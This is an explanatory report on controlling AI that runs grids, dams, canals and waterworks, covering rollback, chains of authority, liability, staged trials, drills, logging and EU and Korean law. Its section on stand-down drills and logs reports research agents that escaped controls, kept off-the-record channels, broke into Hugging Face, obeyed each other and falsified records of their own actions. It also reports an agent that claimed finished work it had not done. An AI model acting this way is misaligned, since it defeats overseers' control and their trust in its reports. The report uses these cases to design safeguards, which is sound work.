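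A vendor that hosts the model may withdraw old versions, so the deployer needs a contract that keeps the old version available. Without one, the deployer may have to roll back to fallback control. If an AI agent keeps notes between tasks, those notes can carry a mistake into the restored version, so staff should set them aside.

A recent copy may already contain the fault. If a wrong calibration takes ten days to show and the plant keeps only the last seven daily copies, all seven will contain it. The plant should also keep some older copies that staff have checked against independent measurements.

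Making changes in stages, with a wait after each one, leaves less to undo. Suppose a change at a canal gate takes 40 minutes to reach the next water-level gauge. An AI that opens the gate by five percentage points every ten minutes will have made four changes before the gauge shows the effect of the first. If it waits 40 minutes after each change, staff have only one to reverse. This is slower, since the fourth change comes two hours after the first instead of half an hour.

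A utility with many similar sites can also try a new version at one of them first. CrowdStrike's faulty file went to customers worldwide at once, and the company later introduced staged releases. A trial at one site limits the harm but can easily miss a fault. If a fault appears at a pumping station on average once in 100 days of operation, a 30-day trial at one station has a 26 per cent chance of revealing it, and the same trial at five stations has a 78 per cent chance. Neither trial would reveal a problem that arises only when thousands of batteries act together.

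### When the old settings are dangerous

Restoring old settings assumes that conditions haven't changed much since those settings were last used. The trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes in August 2012, partly because this assumption was wrong. The firm had installed new software on seven of eight servers. The eighth still had old code, which responded to a marker in customers' orders by sending out large numbers of unintended trades. According to a US Securities and Exchange Commission order (2013), staff then removed the new software from the other seven servers. This made the problem worse, because the old code on those servers began responding to the marker too.

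Restoring a physical system to an earlier state can kill someone. If grid operators restore the morning's breaker positions, they could send current into a line that a crew has since started to repair. Dam operators could flood a valley during a storm by returning a gate to the opening that was correct before the storm began.

After the accident at Cleveland Dam, Metro Vancouver first locked the gate to prevent another release. With heavy rain on the way, it then lowered the lake below the gate and took the gate out of service for the winter so that water could spill over freely. The following February, it prepared to test the gate with the lake still below it, so that a mistake would release no water.

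Under federal regulations, the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers keeps written water control manuals for its reservoirs and revises them when conditions change, for example when there is new development downstream. Restoring a configuration saved before such a revision may allow releases that are no longer safe.

Each saved configuration should list the conditions it was meant for, such as the range of water levels, the season and the equipment in service. Staff should compare the list with current readings before they load the configuration. If the conditions don't match, they should use fallback control or choose new settings.

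A rollback must also be possible after the AI has reached its limits. At the pumping station, a faulty AI could use up its daily limit on pressure changes, and the checker would then block the change that corrects the fault. The operator should send the correction from the operators' console, where the permitted pressure range still applies but the AI's daily limit doesn't.

### Who gives orders on a power grid

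Power grids have well-developed rules about who may order a change and who must obey. In North America, the main rules for grid operators are in NERC's *Transmission Operations* standard, TOP-001. It requires the transmission operator, the organisation that runs part of the high-voltage network, to keep its area reliable by acting itself or by issuing operating instructions to others.

Power-station operators, local distribution companies and the balancing authority, which matches supply and demand in an area, must comply with these instructions. They may refuse only if they physically cannot comply or if doing so would violate safety, equipment, regulatory or statutory requirements. Anyone who cannot comply must tell the transmission operator.

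Suppose an AI raises the output of a battery fleet and overloads a line. The transmission operator instructs the fleet's operator to return to the previous output and hold it. The fleet's operator cannot refuse on the grounds that the AI forecasts a profit, since lost revenue isn't one of the exceptions. It can refuse if the order would damage the batteries, but it must then inform the transmission operator, who can instruct someone else. NERC's glossary defines an operating instruction as a command by operating personnel, so an AI's recommendation becomes one only when a person issues it.

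The reliability coordinator ranks above the transmission operators and oversees a wider area. Under NERC's *Reliability Coordination* (2017), transmission operators and everyone below them must obey its instructions, with the same exceptions. The standard's explanatory notes quote the federal regulator's view that such directives should be "mandatory at all times, and not just during emergencies". The regulator's example was a decision to alter or maintain the state of equipment on the network, which would include a rollback order. If the duty to obey applied only in emergencies, a battery owner could lose minutes arguing about whether there was one.

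The transmission operator must also tell the reliability coordinator, and the neighbours it knows to be affected, about any operation that causes or could cause an emergency. After the grid exceeds an operating limit, the operator must report to the coordinator what it did to bring the grid back within limits.

NERC cited the August 2003 blackout, which cut power to about 50 million people, to argue for a clear division of responsibilities between coordinators and transmission operators. FERC, the US energy regulator, approved the revised rules in *Order No. 817* (2015). Alberta will have a similar arrangement from January 2028, when AESO's *Transmission Operations* will place the province's system operator above the operators of individual facilities, with the same exceptions.

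These rules don't cover many small batteries and solar installations, so a company that controls thousands of home batteries may have to accept similar duties by contract. The rules also don't settle who may switch an AI back on. The closest provision in NERC's standard requires transmission operators to give their control-room staff authority to approve planned maintenance of monitoring and control equipment. A deployer could apply the same principle to an AI by having engineers decide whether it is fit to return and the operator on duty decide when it returns.

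Whoever repaired the AI shouldn't be the only person to approve its return. DeBardeleben (2026) argues similarly in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* that when AI agents run scientific computers, the process that proposes an action should not be its only approver and auditor. The paper offers reasoning rather than field evidence, but accident investigators and financial auditors have long followed the same principle.

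### Dams and rivers

Unlike a grid operator, who can order another company to reduce its output, a dam operator can't order people out of a river. At the US Bureau of Reclamation, which runs many dams in the western states, a local manager signs each dam's emergency plan and makes sure staff carry it out, according to the bureau's *Emergency Action Planning for Water Impoundment Structures* (2024). Staff respond under the leadership of the manager's office and notify the public safety agencies, which are responsible for warning and evacuating residents.

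The two sides agree in advance on which conditions trigger a notification. Each office needs a backup for its ordinary telephones, such as radio or satellite phones, and tests its communications every year. For dams, the Bureau alternates between discussion exercises and fuller exercises over a four-year cycle, and invites the affected towns and tribes.

A rollback at a dam needs two orders at once, one to reverse the gate's movement and one to the people who warn the public. Emergency plans that cover only dam collapse would not cover an AI opening a sound gate by mistake. India's Central Water Commission guidelines avoid this gap by covering large releases as well as dam failure, and the Government of Ontario's *Public safety for dam owners* tells owners to protect the public from hazards of a dam's operation.

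A chain of telephone calls would have been too slow at Cleveland Dam. Metro Vancouver has since installed audible and visible alarms along the river and added a phone alert system. If an AI controls a gate, its deployer could link such alarms to the gate's position sensor, so that they sound when the gate moves further than planned, even if no one has yet decided that the AI made a mistake.

### Land with several authorities

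Land management often has no equivalent of a reliability coordinator. A park agency that leases a Felixer, a device that poisons cats, can switch it off, but the landowner controls access to the site, a wildlife authority issues the permit, and an Indigenous community may hold rights over the same land. If the device kills protected animals, each may claim a say in what happens next.

A 2017 law recognised New Zealand's Whanganui River as a legal person. Two people act on its behalf, one nominated by the Crown and one by the Māori tribes with interests in the river. The law left existing permits and private property rights in place. If an AI mismanaged a water diversion there, the company with the permit could correct the flow on its own, but repairing the river would involve people who have no access to the company's controls.

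Authority to reverse a setting doesn't include authority to repair environmental damage. A farm may need a permit to pump river water back into a wetland, and restocking a lake with the wrong fish could do more harm. The United Nations Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples (2007) calls on states to seek Indigenous peoples' free and informed consent before approving projects that affect their lands. A deployer can apply the same principle by agreeing on repair plans with the community before the AI starts work.

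A workable rule for shared land is that any party with authority over the site can have the AI stopped, but all of them must agree before it is switched back on. This gives every party a veto, which one of them could misuse to extract concessions. The rule is also unsafe where stopping does harm, such as when the AI runs a pump that keeps a wetland alive, so fallback control has to keep such equipment running during the dispute.

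### A decision table

A deployer could divide authority as follows and write the division into its contracts and operating procedures.

| Party | What it may order | When it learns of a rollback | Its part in switching the AI back on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator on duty | Removal of the AI; return to an approved configuration that suits current conditions | At once | Confirms that conditions are suitable, and can refuse |
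| AI vendor | Withdrawal of its own model, but no commands to equipment | Within hours, if the model may be at fault | Explains the fault and the repair, but doesn't approve the restart |
| Regulator | Suspension of the AI, and repairs where the law allows | At once if the public is in danger; otherwise as the permit requires | Approves the restart after serious harm |
| Neighbouring system | A rollback, if a prior agreement gives it that right | Before the effects reach it, if possible | Gets notice, and can object if it is still recovering |

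Where a grid or river authority oversees the operator, as a reliability coordinator does on the power grid, its instructions take priority unless following them would be unsafe or illegal. The operator still needs standing permission to act without waiting for them, because the authority may be unreachable during a storm.

The deployer should also agree with the other parties how to settle foreseeable conflicts.

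**The operator and a neighbour disagree about whether there is an emergency.** Under NERC's *Coordination Among Reliability Coordinators*, coordinators who disagree must all act as though the emergency exists. The coordinator that identified it writes the action plan, and the others carry it out unless doing so would violate safety or legal requirements. This rule risks false alarms to avoid missing an emergency, which is reasonable when the response has minor consequences and is reversible. It suits rivers less well because an unnecessary release of water can cause a flood.

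**Two parties set different limits.** When operating limits on the grid differ, NERC requires transmission operators to follow the most restrictive one. That rule works for two maximum loads on the same power line, but not when one authority requires a river flow of at least 5 cubic metres a second for fish and another allows at most 4 during a drought. In that case, the agreement has to name who decides.

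If a vendor wants to withdraw its model during a storm and the model is working, the operator should decide when to hand over control, because a handover adds risk. If the vendor has evidence that the model is giving dangerous commands, the operator should switch to fallback control first and discuss the evidence later.

If a regulator orders the operator to restore a plant's old settings, but conditions have changed and those settings would now be dangerous, the operator moves the plant to a safe state, immediately explains the danger to the regulator, and proposes an alternative.

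Agreements like these go out of date. NERC requires reliability coordinators to review their joint procedures every year, with no more than 15 months between reviews, and to get written agreement to each update from every coordinator that would have to act.

### Paying for harm that nobody can reverse

When rollback fails, the law can require the responsible company to repair what it can and make up for the rest. Under the EU's Environmental Liability Directive of 2004, the company has to restore the damaged site as far as possible and improve another site if the first cannot fully recover. It also has to compensate for environmental losses in the meantime. For activities such as storing water behind a dam under a permit or spraying pesticides, this duty can apply even if the company was not at fault. But member states may spare a company the cost if it wasn't negligent and kept to its permit.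 The directive doesn't compensate people who lose a home or a relative, so they have to rely on national law.

American agencies often calculate the loss in the meantime with a method called habitat equivalency analysis. Suppose an AI drains 10 hectares of wetland, which then recover steadily over 20 years. On average, half of the wetland's value is missing during that time, so the loss is

10 × 20 × 0.5 = 100 hectare-years

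If the company improves other land so that each hectare gains half the value of a healthy wetland for 25 years, each hectare contributes 12.5 hectare-years, so the company has to improve 8 hectares. The agencies usually give later benefits less weight. If the improvement takes effect only after five years, and benefits count for 3 per cent less with each year of delay, the company needs to improve about 11 hectares. The method treats wetlands as interchangeable, so it is of little use if the drained wetland contained the last population of a frog species.

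The company may no longer exist by the time the bill arrives. The economist Steven Shavell showed in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) that a company has too little reason to be careful if it could cause more damage than it can pay for. A company with $500,000 in assets can lose only $500,000, whether its AI does $1 million or $50 million of damage.

A financial guarantee reduces this problem by setting the money aside, for example through insurance, a trust fund or a bank bond. American law has required coal-mining companies to post such bonds since 1977, which must be large enough for the authorities to finish restoring the land if the company doesn't. The EU directive encourages financial guarantees but lets member states decide whether to require them.

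The guarantee should be larger than the average repair cost. Suppose replanting a riverbank costs $400,000, ten years of monitoring cost $200,000, and there is a 30 per cent chance that the plants die and have to be replaced at the same cost. The average total is $720,000, but the total rises to $1 million if the first planting fails, so a guarantee of $720,000 would have a 30 per cent chance of falling short.

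A small farm may be unable to afford a guarantee even if its AI is safe. The regulator can require a smaller guarantee for a machine whose operating limits keep the worst possible damage small. This also gives owners a reason to accept tighter limits.

The deployer and the vendor should agree in advance how to share the costs. Software contracts often cap what the vendor has to pay, for instance at a year's fees. If those fees are $60,000 and the AI causes $2 million of damage, the deployer would have to pay the remaining $1.94 million. A vendor that won't accept a higher cap should at least have to preserve the evidence. DeBardeleben points out that liability gives organisations a reason to prevent harm but doesn't stop the AI from taking a bad action, so the deployer still needs controls that can stop one beforehand.

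Records can be deleted before anyone discovers the damage. NERC requires reliability coordinators to keep voice recordings for 90 days and documents for 12 months, which may be long enough for a power failure that everyone notices at once. But salt can take years to ruin a field, and the EU directive allows authorities to pursue environmental damage for up to 30 years. A deployer whose AI manages soil, water or wildlife should therefore keep its records of commands, approvals and rollbacks for decades.

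## Testing the controls and widening the AI's authority in stages

A deployer can't know that its limits, approval thresholds, stop control and rollback plan work until it has tested them. The AI needs testing too, and it should start where a mistake would do no harm and gain authority only as evidence accumulates.

### Five stages of trials

| Stage | What the AI does | What the deployer should show before the next stage |
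|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Controls a computer model of the plant | The model reproduces past events at the plant, and the AI handles both ordinary days and stress scenarios |
| Real controllers, simulated plant | Sends commands to real local controllers, which a computer supplies with simulated sensor readings | The checker blocks every forbidden command; the stop control, handover and rollback work at real speed |
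| Shadow mode | Makes decisions on live data, but nothing carries them out | Engineers find few enough faults in a large enough sample |
| Human-approved operation | Acts once a person agrees | The fault rate is acceptable even without a reviewer, and staff have passed their drills |
| Limited independent operation | Acts alone within narrow limits | The record at the current limits justifies widening one of them |

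A simulation needs good measurements of the real system. According to NS Energy's *DSOs Turn to AI for Grid Stability*, the German utility Stadtwerk am See and its research partners simulated AI grid control with data from an industrial estate in Friedrichshafen. But many German grid operators know very little about the state of individual lines, so they would have to install meters first.

Hardware-in-the-loop testing connects real controllers to a simulated plant and reveals faults that a pure simulation leaves out. For example, a controller might read "0.5" as half a per cent open when the AI means half open, or a heartbeat signal might arrive too late. Engineers can also let a simulated tank overflow to see what happens.

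Shadow mode can test single decisions but not a sequence of them, because the AI's proposals aren't carried out. Suppose the water in a canal is too low and the AI proposes opening a gate by five percentage points. The gate doesn't move, so five minutes later the AI proposes the same change again. Engineers can't tell from the log whether it would have stopped once the water rose. They have to test that in simulation, and later in live operation with a person approving each step.

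During human-approved operation, the deployer should count every wrong proposal as a fault, including those the reviewer caught, because the reviewer won't be there at the next stage. The deployer should also score the AI using independent measurements. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) reports a test in which one AI model submitted finished work in every trial, but an outside check found that it had solved the task in only 44 per cent.

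Jarmak would widen an agent's authority one step at a time within a single class of action, and wouldn't count evidence from one class towards another. A year of good five-point gate changes would therefore not justify letting the agent release water from a reservoir. Jarmak would also always require approval for some actions, however good the record, which is sensible for irreversible actions that can wait.

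Electricity organisations have begun to publish tools for staged adoption. Idaho National Laboratory's *Welcome to COGNITO* describes a planning tool for utilities that sets baselines, targets and criteria for moving from a pilot to full production. The laboratory's *Cognito Workbook 2026* sorts possible uses of AI into ready now, emerging or future. EPRI, an American electricity research institute, offers risk-assessment tools for use before deployment. *Managing Risks of AI Tools in Power Utilities*, by Parhizkar and Haghighat Manesh, proposes a framework for phased adoption.

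Whichever tool a utility uses, it should write down its criteria before the trial starts, because a team that has spent a year on a pilot will be tempted to call any result good enough.

### What 3,000 actions without a fault show

If an AI fails in a share r of its actions, and the actions are independent, the chance of n actions in a row without a fault is

(1 − r)ⁿ

An AI that fails once in 1,000 actions has about a 5 per cent chance of completing 3,000 without a fault. Engineers who see no faults in 3,000 representative actions can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.1 per cent. At 20 actions a day, collecting that many takes 150 days.

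A single fault makes the trial considerably longer.

| Faults during the trial | Actions needed to put the rate below 0.1% | Days at 20 actions a day |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 150 |
| 1 | 4,750 | 238 |
| 2 | 6,300 | 315 |

The deployer has to decide in advance how long the trial will last and how many faults to accept. If the deployer restarts the count after every fault but repairs nothing, an AI with a true failure rate of 0.1 per cent has a 5 per cent chance of passing on each attempt, and is more likely than not to pass at least once in 14 attempts.

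Real actions are rarely independent. Twenty gate changes on the same calm day are much alike, so together they provide less evidence than 20 changes on different days. Statisticians correct for this by calculating an effective number of actions,

n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

where m is the number of actions a day and ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of actions on the same day. If ρ is 0.1, the 3,000 actions count as only about 1,030, which puts the failure rate below 0.3 per cent rather than 0.1. The trial would need 435 days to reach the original target. Software that acts every five minutes would reach 3,000 actions in less than 11 days, but all of them would come from the same week and a half of weather.

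At 20 actions a day, a failure rate of 0.1 per cent means about seven faults a year. That may be tolerable if each fault moves a gate by two percentage points, but not if each could flood a road. Showing that the rate is below 0.01 per cent would take ten times as long, or more than four years. Where one fault could do serious damage, the deployer has to rely on tight limits, because no trial of reasonable length can show that the failure rate is low enough.

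### Floods, fires and grid emergencies

The calculation applies only to conditions like those in the sample. A flood that comes on average once in ten years has about a 4 per cent chance of starting during a 150-day trial. Suppose such a flood lasts two days. At 20 actions a day, the AI takes 73,000 actions in ten years, including 40 during the flood. If it gets all 40 wrong and everything else right, its failure rate is 0.055 per cent, well below the target.

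Stress scenarios let engineers measure the failure rate in emergencies separately. If the AI handles 60 independent simulated floods without a fault, its failure rate in floods of that kind is probably below 5 per cent. Showing that the rate is probably below 1 per cent takes 300 floods without a fault. Sixty versions of the same storm with slightly different rainfall would provide little more evidence than one, so the set should include past floods, larger ones, and floods combined with other problems, such as a stuck gauge, a failed radio link or a fire that needs the same water.

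Some scenarios should be unlike anything in the AI's training, for example a landslide that blocks half the canal. In those cases the right response is usually to hand over control, and engineers should score whether the AI or its monitor does so in time.

Simulations are least reliable in extreme conditions, because engineers have few measurements of real disasters to compare them with. A pass in a simulated flood is therefore weaker evidence that the AI can cope with a real one, though a failure is still a strong reason not to let it act during floods. A deployer that can't get good evidence can have the checker withdraw the AI's authority whenever the river rises above a set level, although the system then loses some efficiency on a few days a year.

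### Returning to an earlier stage

An AI may no longer be fit for the authority it was given a year ago. *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (2026), a study of AI incidents, reports that 90.6 per cent of the systems involved had no monitoring at the time of the incident. The true share may be lower, because incident records can omit safeguards that existed. The study recommends that organisations decide in advance what would lead them to retire a system, and set alerts for when the system departs from a baseline measured before deployment.

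It also distinguishes several kinds of drift, gradual changes that make past performance a poor guide. In data drift, the inputs change, for example when a river becomes saltier. In concept drift, the same inputs come to require a different answer. For example, if a waterworks switches to a weaker coagulant, the same muddy water needs a larger dose. Comparing inputs with the training data would not reveal this change, so the deployer should also track how well the AI predicts the results of its actions.

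| Trigger | Example of a rule | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Drift | Errors in the AI's two-hour forecast of the water level are twice the baseline for a week | Return to human approval |
| New model version | Any change to the model, its instructions or its tools | Repeat the simulation and controller tests, then shadow mode |
| Unfamiliar season | River flow or temperature is outside the range covered by the trials | Require human approval while it lasts |
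| More rejected or reversed actions | Eight or more in a week, when the average is about three | Go back one stage and find the cause |

The threshold of eight assumes 140 actions a week, of which people normally reject or reverse 2 per cent. At that rate, chance alone would produce eight or more rejections or reversals in a week about once every two and a half years. A threshold of seven would cause a false alarm about every nine months. A week without rejections can also be a sign that people are approving actions without properly checking them.

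A new version of the AI doesn't always need a full new trial. Engineers can run the old and new versions on the same live data and compare them decision by decision. Jarmak recommends this approach for evaluations because it gives more precise results than comparing overall scores. If the two versions differ in 100 of 3,000 decisions, experts mainly need to examine those 100. This works only if the old version has a good record, and it provides no new evidence about conditions in which neither has run.

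The checker should apply the seasonal rule automatically. For example, if the trials covered river flows from 5 to 40 cubic metres a second, the checker should start sending the AI's proposals to an operator when the flow reaches 41. A person who has looked at the evidence should decide whether to move the AI forward again.

### Drills for stopping, manual takeover and rollback

Staff can practise all three on the irrigation canal from the earlier example, which overflows 40 minutes after the AI opens the wrong gate. The results here are invented to show what staff can learn from the measures.

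| Measure | How staff measure it | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time until the last command | From the stop order to the last AI command that a gate controller accepts | 2 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Share of queued actions cancelled | Cancelled gate movements divided by all those waiting | 100% | 47 of 50 (94%) |
| Time to competent manual control | From the handover until the operator has the level in the permitted range and can keep it there unaided for an hour | 20 minutes | 35 minutes |
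| Time to complete a rollback | From the order until the settings match the approved configuration and independent gauges confirm the result | 60 minutes | 50 minutes |

Even with a cancellation rate of 94 per cent, one of the three remaining commands could open the largest gate at 2 a.m., so staff should find out where each one was waiting. The third measure includes an hour of steady control because an operator can take over within a minute and then overcorrect for half an hour.

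The manual drill prepares staff for a night when fallback control also fails. If staff need 5 minutes to detect the fault, 2 to stop the AI and 35 to gain control by hand, the canal will have overflowed before the 42 minutes are up. The canal company could train its operators more often, or give them more time by reducing the largest gate movement the AI may make.

The first drills should take place in calm weather, with a second operator ready to help. Later drills should come without warning, at night, with the smallest crew the rota allows. Some rollback drills should include a saved configuration that is wrong for the current river level, to test whether staff notice and refuse to load it. In others, the person with rollback authority should be unreachable.

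Drills are better at finding faults than at proving reliability. Ten successful drills in a row are compatible with a true failure rate of up to 26 per cent. Parts of the stop control can easily be tested much more often. If a program checks the stop signal every day without moving a gate, 300 successes put the signal's failure rate below 1 per cent, although they don't show that the operators would press the stop button.

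Tests should also cover crashes. Jarmak describes killing an agent's software at five points in a task, from before the task starts until after the agent has recorded the result. If the agent crashes after sending a command but before recording it, it may send the command again when it restarts. Repeating a command to set a valve to 55 per cent does no harm, but repeating a command to add 50 kilograms of chlorine doubles the dose. Commands that specify a final state are therefore safer than commands that specify an amount to add.

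### Stand-down drills with groups of agents

A stand-down drill tests whether an AI agent that has been told to stop can still reach any system or is still acting. Homeland Security Newswire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* argues that organisations should give agents no access until they pass, and that agents that work as a team must be tested together.

An incident at OpenAI in July 2026 shows why. The company was testing the hacking skills of several AI models. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet, communicated through unauthorised channels and broke into systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. An internal research model was mainly responsible.

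METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). About 700 of the agents joined an attack. Together they reached goals that none could have reached alone, so tests of single agents would have missed much of the danger.

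These were research systems with reduced safeguards, so the incident is limited evidence of how a utility's agents would behave. In a later test, OpenAI found that the setup it uses for customers could reduce a model's tendency to break into infrastructure more than 100-fold. The investigators also had only six days on site, and they relied heavily on AI to analyse transcripts that were too long to read. The incident is mainly relevant to utilities that give several language-model agents access to shared files and tools.

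OpenAI's account suggests two features for a realistic drill. The company's models had never solved most of the tasks the agents discussed, and agents stuck on them tried increasingly risky methods. A drill should therefore include an impossible task, such as finding a gate schedule that meets two contradictory water orders. One agent paused because it doubted it had permission, then continued when another agent told it to go ahead. To test for this, staff can stop an agent, have another agent tell it to resume work, and check that it stays stopped.

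A water company might have separate agents for forecasts, gate schedules, gate commands, maintenance and reports. It could run the drill on a simulated plant as follows.

1. Staff give the agents a shared job and let them work until each has commands or messages waiting.
2. They stop one agent and check whether another takes over its forbidden work.
3. They stop all five and try each agent's credentials on every system in the inventory.
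4. They watch for commands, new processes and network traffic for at least a day, since a scheduled job may start overnight.

Five agents can form 26 groups of two or more, and ten can form 1,013, so nobody can test every combination in a large team. The full team and the groups that share files or equipment are the most useful to test.

An agent may also keep working because nobody told it that its authority had ended. Jarmak proposes numbering each period of authority and attaching the number to every command. When control changes hands, the checker moves to the next number and rejects any command that carries the old one. This works even if the old agent doesn't cooperate or hasn't been told about the change. Staff can test this by reconnecting a stopped agent and letting it send its remaining commands.

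Even simple controllers should be tested together if they affect the same water. When staff stop the AI at an upstream gate, another AI downstream may react to the falling water level by closing its own gate, which could leave farms farther downstream without water.

### A framework with 111 controls

A much longer list of checks comes from Suhail Ahmad Rana, a specialist in industrial cyber security. His Adaptive AI Governance Framework for the Electric Sector, posted on the research site SSRN in April 2026, contains 111 controls in 11 risk areas. *AI governance and OT security for critical infrastructure* presents the framework as an addition to NERC's cyber-security standards, which Rana says leave gaps. He says no mandatory standard covers the integrity of AI models on the high-voltage grid, drift detection, or the influence of AI output on operators.

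Rana's page offers pilot assessments but mentions no completed one, so there is no published evidence that a utility using the framework has fewer failures. The framework can still help a utility find gaps in its plans. Its 111 controls are not equally important, since a small utility could complete most of the paperwork and still have a stop control that fails. An assessor should ask for a test result for each control as well as the document describing that control.

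### Logs, near misses and investigations

After a fault, investigators need to reconstruct what the AI received, what it proposed, what the checker and the operator decided, and what the equipment did. Each log entry should include the sensor readings, the model version and the measured result. All device clocks must also agree. If the gate controller's clock is ten seconds slow, the gate may seem to have moved before the AI sent the command.

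Storage is rarely an obstacle. Software that makes 11,500 decisions a day, with 2 kilobytes for each, produces about 8 gigabytes a year.

The AI must not be able to alter the log. In the July incident, agents researched ways to falsify the records of their own actions, and Wijk and colleagues found small falsifications in about 7 per cent of the transcripts they evaluated. A utility can send its log through a one-way link to a computer that can add entries but not change them. The checker and the controllers should supply the entries, because an agent that controls its own tools may be able to make one command look like another before it is recorded.

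A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but didn't, such as a dangerous command that the checker blocked. Near misses are more common than accidents, so they reveal weaknesses sooner. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several. According to OpenAI, an internal team noticed the agents' message board and forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled a related outage in early July didn't know the significance of what the team had found. Staff rebuilt the affected service, and the agents soon set up a new message board.

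OpenAI has since set clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern, who can stop a run and who can approve a restart. A utility could require that any attempt by an AI to exceed its permissions be reported the same day to someone who can suspend the trial, even if the checker blocked the attempt. That person would receive many harmless reports, since a checker can refuse many commands while a model is still learning the limits, as in Joo and Kim's test. The utility could put familiar kinds of refusal in a weekly summary and send only new kinds immediately.

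People also have to be willing to report their own mistakes. Since 1976, pilots in the United States have been able to report safety problems confidentially to NASA, which doesn't regulate them. Prompt reporting can also protect them from penalties for unintentional violations. An operator who approved a wrong gate change and caught it a minute later should have similar protection, because otherwise nobody else may learn of the mistake.

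According to The Decoder, METR wants investigations of AI incidents to establish facts including which models were involved, under what conditions, which safeguards were active, what caused the behaviour and whether the planned repairs would address that cause. A full investigation can take weeks or months, so METR suggests a narrower one to get the basic facts published sooner. Neighbouring utilities that run the same model would need those facts within days. Meanwhile the plant can run on fallback control, which removes much of the pressure to restart the AI before anyone knows what went wrong.

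## Checking what current law requires

Most of the controls described so far are voluntary. General laws on drinking water, worker safety and the environment apply whatever software a utility uses, and North American grid operators already have binding rules on who may give orders. But as of early October 2026, few laws written for AI required an approval step, a stop control or a rollback plan for physical equipment.

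A deployer checking such a law needs to know whether it covers the system, whether its duties fall on the deployer or the developer, and when those duties start. Several well-publicised American proposals would place no duty on a utility.

### High-risk systems in the European Union

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, reserves many of its strictest duties for "high-risk" systems. Annex III's list of these systems includes AI intended as a safety component in managing and operating critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. An AI that forecasts a water company's electricity bill is therefore not high-risk merely because a water company uses it.

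Article 3 defines a safety component as one that performs a safety function, or whose failure or malfunction endangers people's health and safety or property. Software that sets chlorine doses at a European waterworks seems to qualify, since a wrong dose can make people ill.

Recital 55, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, describes safety components of infrastructure more narrowly, as systems that directly protect the infrastructure, people or property but that the infrastructure doesn't need in order to function. One example it gives is a system that monitors water pressure. A company could argue that its dosing software isn't a safety component because it is part of the plant's normal operation. A regulator could reply that the plant doesn't need the software to function because it can run on fallback control. Recitals help courts interpret a law but cannot override its articles,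 so a cautious deployer would treat the dosing software as high-risk.

CISA and its partner agencies advise operators to keep language models out of safety decisions. Under the narrow reading, a European utility that followed this advice and used AI only for routine control might not be subject to the high-risk duties, even though routine control of a valve can overflow a tank.

Article 6 also exempts a listed system if it poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it only performs a narrow procedural task or prepares material for a person's assessment. The provider, usually the developer, must document why the exemption applies.

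### Forests, farms and wildlife

The table applies Annex III to systems like those described earlier. The answers are interpretations of the text, and a regulator or court could disagree.

| System | High-risk under Annex III? |
|---|---|
| AI that shuts off a pump when pressure in a water main gets too high | Yes |
| AI that sets chlorine doses at a waterworks | Probably, though recital 55 leaves room for doubt |
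| AI that dispatches a battery fleet | Only if a malfunction would endanger people or property, which depends partly on the fleet's size |
| AI that controls an irrigation canal | Unclear, because the Act doesn't define "supply of water" |
| AI that decides when to close a storm-surge barrier | Probably not, because the list doesn't mention flood protection |
| AI that sets fertiliser doses | No |
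| AI that selects and fells trees | No |
| AI that identifies and poisons feral cats | No |

Annex III of the EU AI Act covers infrastructure, biometrics, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and the courts, but has no entry for farming, forestry or wildlife. A robot sprayer may still fall under separate EU laws on machinery and pesticides.

The AI Act's definition of a serious incident includes serious harm to the environment, and providers of high-risk systems have to report such incidents. If a waterworks' AI released chlorine into a river and killed the fish, its provider would have to report it. The Act wouldn't require a report if a farm's AI sprayer killed the fish with pesticide, because the sprayer isn't on the Act's list of high-risk systems.

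The European Commission can't easily close this gap. Article 7 lets it add uses to Annex III, but only within the areas already listed and only for risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. Adding wildlife or forestry as an area would require new legislation.

### Human oversight and halting in a safe state

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, notice when it behaves abnormally, and disregard, override or reverse its output. They must also be able to interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it "to a halt in a safe state", and they must remain aware of automation bias.

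The article doesn't require a person to approve each action. Oversight must match the system's risks, autonomy and context, so a person on the loop may be enough for routine dosing. The article's only specific rule on approval requires two people to confirm a match made by remote biometric identification.

The wording on stopping is weaker than it looks because it requires the AI system to halt safely, not the equipment it controls. If an engineer stops an AI that operates an irrigation canal, the software may shut down cleanly while a gate stays open and the canal overflows. The developer could still claim to have met the wording, although the article's stated aim is to prevent risks to health and safety, and Article 9 requires the developer to manage them. The deployer should therefore ask for a stop that also leaves the canal in a safe state. Similarly, reversing an output can restore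 a gate's setting but doesn't recover water that has already flowed through.

Article 26 requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. If deployers have reason to think the system presents a risk, they must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities. They must also keep the system's logs for at least six months, which is far too short for slow-developing damage such as salty soil.

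A utility can also become a provider by building a high-risk system for its own use or by giving a general-purpose AI system a high-risk purpose. A water company that connected a general language-model agent to its emergency valves would have to do the developer's testing and documentation as well as its own oversight.

None of these duties on high-risk systems applies yet. They were due to start for Annex III systems in August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027. Systems already on the market by then are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by a later deadline. A private utility that installs an AI system in early 2027 might therefore run it for years without having to meet Article 14.

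### Energy and drinking water in South Korea

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. It imposes extra duties on "high-impact" AI, meaning systems in listed fields that could significantly affect or endanger people's lives, physical safety or basic rights. The list includes energy supply, drinking water production and the safe operation of nuclear facilities.

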